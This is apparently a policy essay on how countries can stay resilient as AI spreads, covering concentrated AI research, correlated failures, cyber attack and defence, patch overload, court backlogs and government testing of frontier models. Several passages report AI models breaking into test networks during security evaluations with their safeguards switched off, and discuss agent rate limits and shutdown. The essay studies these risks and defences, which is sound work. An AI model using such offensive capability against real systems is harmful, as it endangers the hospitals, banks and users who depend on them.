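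Anyone can use a published result for free. In 2022 Google DeepMind and a European research institute put AlphaFold's predicted structures for about 200 million proteins online, where biologists anywhere could look them up without owning any AI. But when DeepMind announced the more powerful AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it kept the code private and limited how many predictions outsiders could make. It released the code to academics six months later, after many scientists had complained.

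AI companies also benefit from published research. OpenAI gave two disproofs of the smooth 4D Poincaré conjecture, one of which relies on "lasagna modules", a tool that Kim Morrison developed with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich and published in 2022. Because only the other disproof has a Lean version, Morrison set up a public project to check the lasagna disproof in Lean and invited everyone to work on it with their own AIs (Morrison, 2026, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*). If universities stopped publishing because companies were faster, the companies would eventually have less research to build on.

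### The lattice results

Anthropic's November results on lattice cryptography are a good test of both arguments, because the company found them privately and then published them. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and finding the point nearest to a given location is very hard when the grid has hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers use problems of this kind to protect data against future quantum computers. The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them faster but gives an attacker more to exploit.

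Anthropic's main result is a quantum attack on some of these structured lattices that takes a "quasi-polynomial" number of steps. The number of steps in an exponential attack might grow like $2^n$, where $n$ measures the size of each structured part, so doubling $n$ from 256 to 512 would raise it from $2^{256}$ to $2^{512}$. A quasi-polynomial number grows more like $n^{\log_2 n}$, so the same change raises it only from $2^{64}$ to $2^{81}$. Making the lattice bigger in this way adds much less protection than cryptographers had thought.

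These growth rates leave out very large factors. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards with this attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Existing attacks need far fewer operations and are still completely impractical. The improvement also doesn't apply directly to the standards, because they become more secure by adding parts, not by enlarging $n$. NIST (2026), the US agency responsible for the standards, assessed the results and said it remained confident in the standards. But the panel expects someone to improve the attack soon.

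Anthropic found the attack with unreleased models and sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16, two weeks before publication (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). Until then, others had to rely on rumours. In *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) wrote on November 27 that he knew a major theoretical result was coming but couldn't describe it, and that he had to take rumours of more dangerous results seriously. The panel announced itself around the same time, amid online speculation that AI had broken encryption (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*).

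The case supports the concentration argument on who made the discovery, who chose the question and who knew first, but it supports the reply on who could use the result afterwards. On November 30 anyone could download the papers, including three that strengthen the case for slower lattice systems without the extra structure. A government in Europe or Africa learned as much as the US government did, but two weeks later, a delay that hardly matters for an attack this impractical.

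But to benefit, a country needs people who can judge the papers. Of the CIRG's 21 members, 14 work at American universities, and none lists a British or Chinese institution. They also used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate its cost. A country without its own lattice experts would have had to take the panel's word that its hospitals' data was safe.

Companies also leave most of what they learn out of their papers. The panel wants AI companies to share which systems they tried to break, which ones they could not break and how much effort they spent on each. Anthropic reported finding no better attacks on unstructured lattices, but papers rarely include such failures. A company that knows about thousands of them knows much better where to look next than a rival that has read only about the successes.

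This result was also unusually easy to publish, because it put nobody in immediate danger and had no obvious commercial value. A company that discovered a profitable drug would have good reason to patent it, and one that broke a widely used cipher would have to decide which governments to warn first.

### Narrower topics and harder reviewing

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao et al., 2024) compared natural scientists who use AI with those who don't, across more than 41 million papers. The AI users published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations and became team leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI use was associated with an overall range of topics about 5 percent narrower and 22 percent less engagement between scientists.

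Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Ambitious scientists with large grants may be more likely to use AI. Their method also misses AI use that a paper doesn't mention, and most of the AI in their data was much simpler than today's agents. The narrowing still makes sense because AI works best where there is plenty of data, and scientists who want quick results will move towards those subjects. Some crowding is useful, since people working on the same question can replicate each other's results.

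Science that concentrates on fewer approaches is less resilient if the most popular one turns out to have a flaw. NIST has chosen HQC, an encryption method that uses different mathematics, as a backup for its lattice standard. It could do so only because some cryptographers had kept working on other approaches while lattices were more popular. A planner who counted papers or citations might well have cut those cryptographers' funding.

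More papers also mean more work for reviewers. If submissions double and the number of willing reviewers stays the same, each paper gets half as much attention. Some reviewers already hand the work to AI. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that AI had written 21 percent of the reviews for the 2026 edition of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The company benefits from a high estimate. An AI reviewer may catch errors that a tired human misses, but if authors and reviewers use the same model, that model could easily overlook its own mistakes.

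### Who will be able to check

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that companies harm the subject by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Mathematicians value solutions mainly as a sign of understanding, and a company can now use AI to produce a solution that nobody understands.

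The Association for Human Mathematics went further and condemned OpenAI's October release, saying that mathematicians hadn't asked for the work. OpenAI had published on the recommendation of an advisory group that includes Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, who are also Fields medallists. Aaronson thinks the association's position is untenable, because open problems belong to anyone who wants to try them and refusing to solve them protects careers more than it serves the public. That is a good answer to the association but only a partial one to the medallists, whose complaint is about what happens after a problem is solved. Aaronson also wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, partly because people who understand the new ideas could find practical uses for them.

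Understanding depends on training, and AI is now good at the work that trains people. Until recently, many of the problems in the physics test would have made good first projects for students, who learned the literature and methods by adapting a known calculation. According to Chandra and colleagues, supervisors can now assign these problems only as exercises, not as original research. Students may still learn from exercises, but they lose the chance to publish an early result that would help them get their next job.

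American undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported by Business Standard. Over two years, undergraduate programmes in the field have lost 18 percent of their students and graduate programmes 27 percent, even though total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Press reports link the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs. Visa restrictions may explain some of the drop in graduate programmes, which rely heavily on foreign students.

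If AI keeps improving, the United States may not need these programmers. But a country that found it had too few people who could check AI-written software would need years to correct the shortage, because most of this year's new undergraduates won't finish until about 2030, and scientific output could keep rising during those years.

### Public programmes for access

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026), published in July, criticised the British government's lack of a strategy and warned that the country's scientists could be cut off from AI, space and quantum technologies (Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026)). In a statement to the Commons, transcribed in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee*, the committee welcomed the technology secretary's wish for sovereign capability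 in frontier models, chips and compute, and asked for more such clarity. It also complained that Britain is much better at research than at turning research into large companies.

The largest American programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy is to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories to AI models, aiming to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The bottleneck formula implies that AI would have to take over at least half of research to double its speed. The order also requires the department to review its robotic laboratories, which matters because robots could shorten experiments that AI models alone can't.

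In December 2025, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed agreements to take part in the American Genesis Mission. The mission therefore relies on the same few companies as everyone else. This dependence is less risky for the United States, whose government has authority over those companies, than it would be for Britain. A smaller programme, the National AI Research Resource pilot, has given American researchers and teachers computing time, data and models since 2024.

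Programmes like these can increase output without adding much resilience. A grant that pays for subscriptions to a foreign model doesn't help once access is cut off. Scientists could still use shared computers and downloaded models, and could do some calculations by hand if they had kept in practice. But a funding agency that counts papers may see little reason to pay for these backups.

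## Accidents, attacks and failures that spread through shared systems

Jackson argues that nations compete on the net benefit they get from AI, which is their gains minus their losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that counts only what AI adds to its output will see backups as waste, because it ignores the losses they can prevent. A country can win the short race to build the most advanced AI, but the gains and losses then arrive over many years. American and Chinese AI strategies both call for risk management, but Jackson finds that neither treats it as a source of national advantage.

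### When a careful follower overtakes the leader

Suppose a leading country gains 10 units a year from AI and loses 4 to incidents, so it keeps 6. A follower starts two years later and also gains 10, but loses only 2, so it keeps 8. After $t$ years the leader has accumulated $6t$ and the follower $8(t-2)$. Both have 48 in year eight, and after that the follower is ahead. If the leader keeps $n_L$ a year and the follower keeps $n_F$ but starts $D$ years late, the follower draws level after

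$$t = \frac{D\,n_F}{n_F - n_L}$$

In Jackson's example, the follower's losses are 5 percent lower than the leader's. If the leader loses 4 units a year, the follower saves 0.2 units a year and needs 62 years to catch up. If the leader loses 9 units a year, the follower saves 0.45 and needs about six and a half years. A small difference in resilience therefore matters only if incidents consume most of what AI produces. Jackson says that incidents so far have done fairly little damage and have mostly hurt the people who caused them, so the 62-year case is closer to present conditions.

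He also assumes, for simplicity, that neither country's costs change over time. His argument can fail if a lead compounds. If gains and losses in both countries grow by 10 percent a year from the moment each starts, the follower in the first example needs about 13 years instead of eight to catch up. If they grow by more than about 14 percent a year, it never catches up, because a two-year head start is then worth more than the follower's lower losses. Many new technologies spread faster than that in their early years, but such growth eventually slows, and a follower that still loses less can then start to close the gap.

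Waiting doesn't protect the follower from the leader's accidents, either. If the leader's incidents set the follower back 1 unit a year from the beginning, the follower loses 2 units before it gains anything, then gains a net 7 a year and catches up with the leader in year 16. If they set it back 2 units a year, it never catches up. So the argument for following carefully depends on how far failures spread.

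### Normal accidents

Jackson expects damaging AI incidents to be routine. He bases this on *Normal Accidents* (1984), in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people design them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect each other in ways that the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't see. They are also tightly coupled, which means that events follow one another too quickly, and with too little slack, for anyone to step in.

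A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can reschedule a lecture if something goes wrong. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple, and everyone can see where it has stopped. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open and let coolant escape while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

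AI agents can make a system more complex and more tightly coupled, since they act in seconds and often respond to other software that nobody is watching. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means. These companies presumably understand their models better than their customers do. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

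Perrow's theory is hard to test, because there is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling, and almost any system looks complex after it has failed. Some researchers also think Perrow was too pessimistic. Studies of aircraft carriers and air traffic control found complex, tightly coupled organisations that had very few serious accidents because they trained constantly and let junior staff stop an operation. But a carrier's crew practises for years with equipment that hardly changes, whereas a company may replace its AI model several times a year.

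Even if accidents are avoidable in principle, it makes sense to loosen the coupling. Jackson recommends limiting how fast agents can act and which systems they can reach, and keeping a way to switch off a single agent. Suppose an agent that should place one order places 1,000 an hour through an eight-hour night. A cap of 10 an hour would reduce the total from 8,000 orders to 80, though it wouldn't prevent the mistake. He also wants data centres to be able to isolate one customer's misbehaving AI without disconnecting everyone else's.

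Companies have too little reason to protect themselves, because part of the benefit goes to others. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, researchers used the term "security externality" for a weakness in one firm that creates risk elsewhere in the economy. A firm may also decide that protecting itself is pointless if a careless supplier could bring it down anyway.

### Ten banks and one supplier

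A correlated failure occurs when many organisations fail at once because they rely on the same component. Suppose each of ten banks has a 1 percent chance of an outage on any given day. If their systems are independent, the chance that all ten have an outage on the same day is $0.01^{10}$, or $10^{-20}$. If all ten rely on one supplier and go down only when it does, they fail together on 1 percent of days, or three to four days a year.

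| Arrangement | Chance that all ten banks are down | Chance that at least five are down |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent systems | $10^{-20}$ | About 1 in 40 million |
| Two independent suppliers with five banks each | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 50 |
| One shared supplier | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Each bank is down equally often in all three cases, so a bank could not see the danger from its own records. The loss to the country differs greatly, because people can use another bank when one is down but may be unable to buy food when all ten are. Splitting the banks between two suppliers makes a total failure a hundred times rarer but doubles the chance that half of them go down. The split is worthwhile if the country can manage with five banks for a day.

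Sharing a small component is enough to create most of the risk. If only a tenth of each bank's outages come from a shared component, such as security software, all ten banks still fail together on about one day in a thousand.

Banks may have good reasons to share a supplier, because a large specialist is often more reliable than ten separate IT departments. Suppose a country has ten banks whose own systems are each down on 1 percent of days, while a specialist's are down on only 0.1 percent. Each bank that switches to the specialist cuts its outages by nine tenths, but once all ten have switched, the country loses its whole banking system for a day about every three years. Preventing this is mainly a job for regulators, because no bank has made a mistake by switching.

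On July 19, 2024, the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These computers made up less than 1 percent of the world's Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

A shared AI model can also fail at many institutions at once without an outage. If ten banks use one model to screen payments, a fraud that gets past it at one bank will probably get past it at the other nine. The service stays up, so no alarm goes off. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes, which is uncertain when their developers train them on much of the same text.

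### Does frontier AI help attackers or defenders more?

Attackers can cause widespread failures if they find a flaw in software that many organisations use. Frontier AI makes such flaws much easier to find, for both attackers and defenders. Project Glasswing, the programme behind Anthropic's April preview of Mythos, gives defenders a head start. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, a government briefing, reports that Mythos has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities.

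Glasswing also helps organisations and countries outside the programme. If a member fixes a flaw in an operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer, but they need to install it before attackers have a similar model. Open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks in mid-2026, which gives a rough idea of how long defenders have. They may have longer with Mythos, because the AI Security Institute cautioned that its measurements don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability. Several months is enough time for a software company that can write a fix in a week, but too little for a hospital that takes a year to install it.

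The AI Security Institute's tests show how fast models' ability to attack computer networks has grown. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). The institute then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and, unlike the earlier network, no deliberate way in.

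Two OpenAI models solved the cyber test Zero Energy in every completed run (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra may still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty.

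The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network, and that a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no real users. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do, and OpenAI offers a less restricted version only to approved security users. But the institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because solving the network doesn't show how much more the models could do.

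*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports more mixed results from a separate set of tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra was a much better attacker than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solving 39 percent of the "hard" challenges compared with 17 percent, but neither model solved any of the "elite" ones.

In May, the UK Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority said in a joint statement that frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do, while working faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale (Muvija M and Abdulla (2026), in *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models*). They warned that malicious use could threaten financial stability as well as individual firms. As in the example of the ten banks, a cheap attack that works on one bank can be tried on others that use the same software.

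Actual attacks have grown more slowly than models' test scores. In September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but attacks had not risen comparably. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). None of these attacks exploited new kinds of weakness. The attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, and mostly hit organisations that had neglected basic security. Keeping the best models from criminals would not have stopped attacks like these.

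Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers can also give AI more freedom than defenders can. An automated system can tell whether an attack has worked, so it can keep trying until one does, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. Defenders have no such clear sign of success, and they work on live systems that people need. A defensive agent that wrongly blocks a hospital's network causes the kind of disruption an attacker would want. Someone therefore has to approve each important action, which slows the defence down.

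Defenders have advantages too. They own the systems, can inspect all the code and can search for flaws before releasing it. Once people install a fix, it keeps working and the attacker's discovery loses its value. The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, expect AI to improve defence over time but also to speed up threats (*The AI shift in cyber risk*). Attackers probably gain more at first, and defenders could gain more later if they can act on what AI finds. In an older assessment, the NCSC predicted a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't. Countries with old equipment and few security staff could fail to keep pace even if the technology eventually favours defence.

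### Patches that arrive faster than people can install them

Finding more flaws creates more work for everyone who uses the software. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand in one month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

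If a hospital's IT staff can test and install 200 patches a month and suppliers start sending 300, the backlog will reach 600 patches, or three months' work, after half a year. These delays are dangerous because attackers can study a published patch to learn what flaw it fixes, then look for organisations that haven't installed it.

The hospital could keep up by skipping the tests. But if a tested patch breaks something one time in 1,000 and an untested one does so one time in 100, the hospital would go from one breakdown every five months to three a month. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a real conflict between patching quickly and patching safely. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, which leaves little time for testing.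 Connecting fewer systems is the more attractive advice, because it makes fewer patches urgent.

A supplier can install patches automatically on every customer's machines. This closes security flaws quickly but risks a failure like CrowdStrike's, which began with an automatic security update. Installing a patch on 1 percent of machines and waiting a day limits the damage from a bad patch, but leaves the other 99 percent open to attack for another day. How long to wait depends on whether attacks or faulty updates pose the greater threat to a country at the time.

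### The outages of November 2026

A series of outages in the United States showed how hard it can be to tell these dangers apart. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, give the following accounts:

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | Email, Teams and Copilot worldwide | A failed server upgrade, partly due to a hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
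| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights nationwide, for more than four hours | A malfunction in its network |
| November 16 | United Airlines | Departing flights | A system outage |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Some payments | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| November 17 | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
| November 17 | Marriott | Sign-ins on its website and app | A technical issue |
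| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information | Scheduled maintenance |

The government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that hackers had caused them, and the companies also reported no such evidence. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI or AI agents. In a separate incident, attackers breached an unclassified CIA system, according to an anonymous source. It isn't clear who was responsible.

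Only one case has direct evidence of a link to AI, and that link is indirect. In October, AI helped uncover serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many of the world's websites, and governments urged organisations to patch them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not come back up as expected after this patching, and that this was what had happened at the NSA. The agency's own explanation was scheduled maintenance, which is compatible with Clayton's because installing patches is maintenance.

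The other outages might have a similar explanation, but nobody has shown that they do. Microsoft hasn't said what its network fix was for, so outsiders can't tell whether a flaw found by AI prompted it. AI also helped find a serious flaw in the programming language Java, but US authorities issued their warning on November 17, too late to explain the earlier failures. The cluster may also look more remarkable than it was, because reporters had more reason to cover a hotel chain's sign-in problems once flights had stopped across the country.

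Urgent patching could still cause correlated failures among organisations that share no supplier. If a government tells everyone to fix the same flaw in the same week, thousands of IT departments change their systems at once, with less testing than usual. Detailed reports from the affected organisations could show whether this happened in November. If most of the failed changes were security patches issued after the PHP warning, the evidence for an indirect link to AI would be much stronger.

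Whatever the cause, disruption continued after the systems were repaired. Airlines were still cancelling and delaying flights after the aviation network came back, because planes and crews were in the wrong places. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, considers it worse that the outages weren't attacks. A company can at least blame an attacker for a breach, whereas failures like these come from work it has to keep doing.

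### Replacing a country's encryption

Encryption is one of the most widely shared components. Banks, hospitals and governments rely on the same few mathematical methods to keep data secret and check who sent it. A large enough quantum computer could break the most common of these methods, so many countries are replacing them with quantum-resistant ones.

The White House estimated in July 2024 that the change would cost US federal agencies about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, not counting national security systems. That is about $650 million a year, or less than 1 percent of what civilian agencies spend on information technology. The national cost will be much higher, because the estimate leaves out state governments, hospitals, banks and other private businesses.

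Much of the expense comes from finding the old encryption, which is often hard to spot inside products that an organisation bought years ago. Some devices can't run the new methods and need replacing. Compared with 64 bytes for a common older type, a digital signature made with the new standard ML-DSA takes at least 2,420 bytes, which can be too much for a small sensor or smart card. Under Britain's timetable, organisations should identify by 2028 what they need to change, upgrade their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035.

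Spies can record encrypted data now and read it later, so the work has to finish long before a suitable quantum computer exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as a simple inequality. Data is at risk if

$$x + y > z$$

where $x$ is the number of years it must stay secret, $y$ is the number of years until the new encryption is in place, and $z$ is the number of years until someone can break the old kind. Take a hospital that has to keep patient records secret for 20 years. If it finishes the change in 2035, the last records it sends under the old encryption are safe only if nobody can break it before 2055. Finishing in 2030 would bring that date forward to 2050.

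AI affects both sides of the inequality. It can help programmers find and replace old encryption, which reduces $y$, but it may also help researchers discover better attacks, which reduces $z$. The replacements could turn out to have weaknesses too, especially if someone improves the lattice attack that Anthropic's models found.

A country can prepare by building systems that let engineers swap one encryption method for another without replacing everything around it. Suppose this flexibility adds 20 percent, or about $1.4 billion, to the federal bill and halves the cost of a second change, saving about $3.6 billion. It would be worth paying for if the chance of needing a second change is above 40 percent. A lower chance would be enough if the second change had to happen in a hurry, because the engineers who replace encryption often also install the patches.

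## Institutional robustness: workload, expertise and accountability

Institutional robustness is the ability of courts, regulators, legislatures and agencies to do their work under heavy load or pressure and to stay accountable. Institutions can fail at this even when all their computers are working. A court may take so long over a case that winning it no longer helps anyone. A regulator may know too little about a product to tell whether it is safe, and a ministry may have little reason to care what the public thinks.

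AI makes legal cases much cheaper to bring. Most of the knowledge about the strongest models is held by the few companies that build them. In the longer term, AI could also make governments less dependent on the people they govern.

### Why a busy office suddenly falls behind

Writing a complaint, a planning objection or a lawsuit used to take hours or require paying a lawyer, so many people never started. AI can now draft one in minutes, but an official still has to read it.

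Suppose an office can clear $C$ cases a day and $D$ new ones arrive. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random and some take longer than others. The average number of days from a case's arrival to its decision is then

$$T = \frac{1}{C - D}$$

An office that can clear 100 cases a day gets these results:

| New cases a day | Average time per case | Compared with 80 a day |
|---|---|---|
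| 80 | 0.05 days | 1 |
| 90 | 0.1 days | 2 times as long |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 4 times as long |
| 99 | 1 day | 20 times as long |
| 110 | Keeps rising | The backlog grows by 10 cases a day |

The office can't save idle hours from a quiet day for a busy one. It has plenty of idle time to catch up with 80 arrivals, but almost none with 99. Going from 80 arrivals to 90 doubles the time per case, while going from 90 to 99 multiplies it by ten. A manager who watches waiting times will therefore get little warning.

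Longer cases cause as much delay as extra ones. If each case takes 20 percent more work, the office can clear only 83 a day, and cases arriving at 80 a day take six times as long as before. If arrivals also rise by a tenth, to 88 a day, the backlog keeps growing, although the office could have handled 88 cases a day of the old length.

A small increase in capacity shortens delays just as sharply. If AI lets the office clear 120 cases a day, each case takes no longer with 99 arrivals a day than it did before with 80. Whether AI overloads an institution therefore depends on whether it speeds up the filing of cases more than the decisions on them.

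### Lawsuits without lawyers

The best measurements come from US federal courts, where people can sue without a lawyer, or "pro se". *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) studied more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases. The share involving people who represented themselves was about 11 percent for years, but had risen to 16.8 percent by fiscal year 2025. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found nearly the same increase in a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, and many of the new plaintiffs had never sued before.

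People without lawyers filed 41,490 cases that year, nearly double the average before AI, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. The increase happened despite a $405 filing fee. State and local courts handle more than 90 percent of American civil cases and mostly charge about half as much, so the effect there may be larger.

AI is a likely cause of the increase in filings by people without lawyers, because the increase is concentrated in cases that need formulaic documents, such as consumer credit disputes, and is absent from more complex ones. Detection software also flags more AI-written text in the filings. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports that the flagged share rose from 0.1 percent in 2019–22 to 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026, but warns that such software is often inaccurate.

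The detected AI text accounts for only part of the rise. If 10.5 percent of the 41,490 filings contained it, that is about 4,400 cases, less than a quarter of the roughly 20,000 extra ones. Either the software misses most AI use, for example because people ask a chatbot for advice and then write the complaint themselves, or something else is also leading people to sue.

Each self-represented case also adds more entries to court records than before AI. TechSpot reports that the total number of entries these cases generate per court in their first 180 days has risen by 158 percent. Since the number of cases nearly doubled, this implies about 30 percent more entries per case. Shah and Levy warn that the surge could overwhelm courts, which need human judgment at every stage (404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*).

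So far, self-represented cases take about as long to resolve as they used to, according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. The courts may have had enough spare capacity, as the imaginary office does at 80 cases a day. Judges may also be coping by spending less time on each filing, which would not show up in how long a case takes.

Results for self-represented plaintiffs have hardly changed either. Judges dismiss 63 percent of their cases, compared with 60 percent before AI, and fewer than 1 percent of these plaintiffs win. Judges dismiss 61.1 percent of complaints with signs of AI text, compared with 53.6 percent of others. But AI may not cause this difference, because people with weak cases are less likely to find a lawyer and so more likely to ask a chatbot.

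Many more people who represent themselves are getting something from the courts. The share of their cases that end in a settlement rose only from about 20 percent to about 23 percent, but filings also grew, so the number of settlements rose from roughly 4,200 a year to 9,500. Some defendants probably paid to avoid the cost of a lawsuit, but others must have owed the money. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* interprets the same data as a hint that AI is helping people reach court without a lawyer. Federal appeals judge Michael Scudder also sees "great promise" in the technology for access to justice.

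This creates problems for the obvious remedies. Higher court fees would mostly deter poor people with good cases, and AI would complete any extra paperwork a court demanded.

Public consultations are easy to flood because commenting is free. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including more than 7 million submitted by one college student. Officials could spot many of the fakes because they repeated the same text under different names. AI can word every comment differently, so officials would find it much harder to tell a fake campaign from a real change in public opinion.

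### Deciding faster

Officials can use AI too. In 2025 British officials used the AI tool Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. At two minutes per response, one person would have needed about 1,700 hours to read them all. Sorting comments is a favourable case, though, because a few mistakes among 50,000 hardly change the overall findings.

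Errors are harder to tolerate in decisions about individuals. In a Home Office pilot, an AI tool that summarised asylum interviews saved 23 minutes a case, but 9 percent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview. Rechecking the whole transcript uses up the time saved, but without that check an official may refuse someone asylum because of something the applicant never said.

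Mistakes also add to the workload when people appeal them. Suppose AI raises the imaginary office's capacity from 100 to 120 cases a day, but 15 percent of its decisions come back and need as much work as a new case. If 99 new cases arrive each day, the total workload is 99/0.85, or about 116 cases a day. The average case then takes about six times as long as it would if no decisions came back.

Australia showed how badly fast decisions can go wrong, even with technology much simpler than frontier AI. From 2016 its welfare agency automatically compared people's benefits with an average of their yearly income and demanded repayment of the difference. Demands rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, which made the agency about fifty times as productive if measured by output alone. But the method was unlawful, because an average can be very misleading when earnings are irregular,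 and the scheme wrongly pursued more than 400,000 people.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes a similar danger in Britain. People often don't know that an AI system has affected them, and there may be nobody who can explain its result. Many regulators deal with some of these harms, but no single body coordinates their work, so victims can find that no regulator offers a remedy. The committee calls for new legislation, but according to Business Quarter, Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first.

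### What governments know about the models

A government that wants to regulate frontier AI has to know what the models can do, but the companies that develop them find out first and decide how much to tell regulators.

Britain has tried to build its own expertise through the AI Security Institute. A minister told Parliament that the institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, all in voluntary collaboration with their developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has attracted leading researchers despite paying less than companies do, and that evaluators elsewhere, including in the United States, use its testing software.

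The UK AI Security Institute cannot force developers to give it their models. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, without submitting it to the institute. Only American organisations tested it (Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in other countries. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week, so not all developers were excluding it.

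On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. It is unclear whether the US government was also behind the Mythos decision. *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) says British officials suspect the institute's access now depends on the US government as well as the companies, and calls the arrangement a system of "patronage".

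The White House reversed its request after 17 days, following lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) calls this a sign of a softer American attitude to international safety work. Narayan was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

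Testing is most useful before a model's release, while defenders still have time to prepare. Any government with enough hardware can test an open-weight model without asking the developer, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, but only after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw it.

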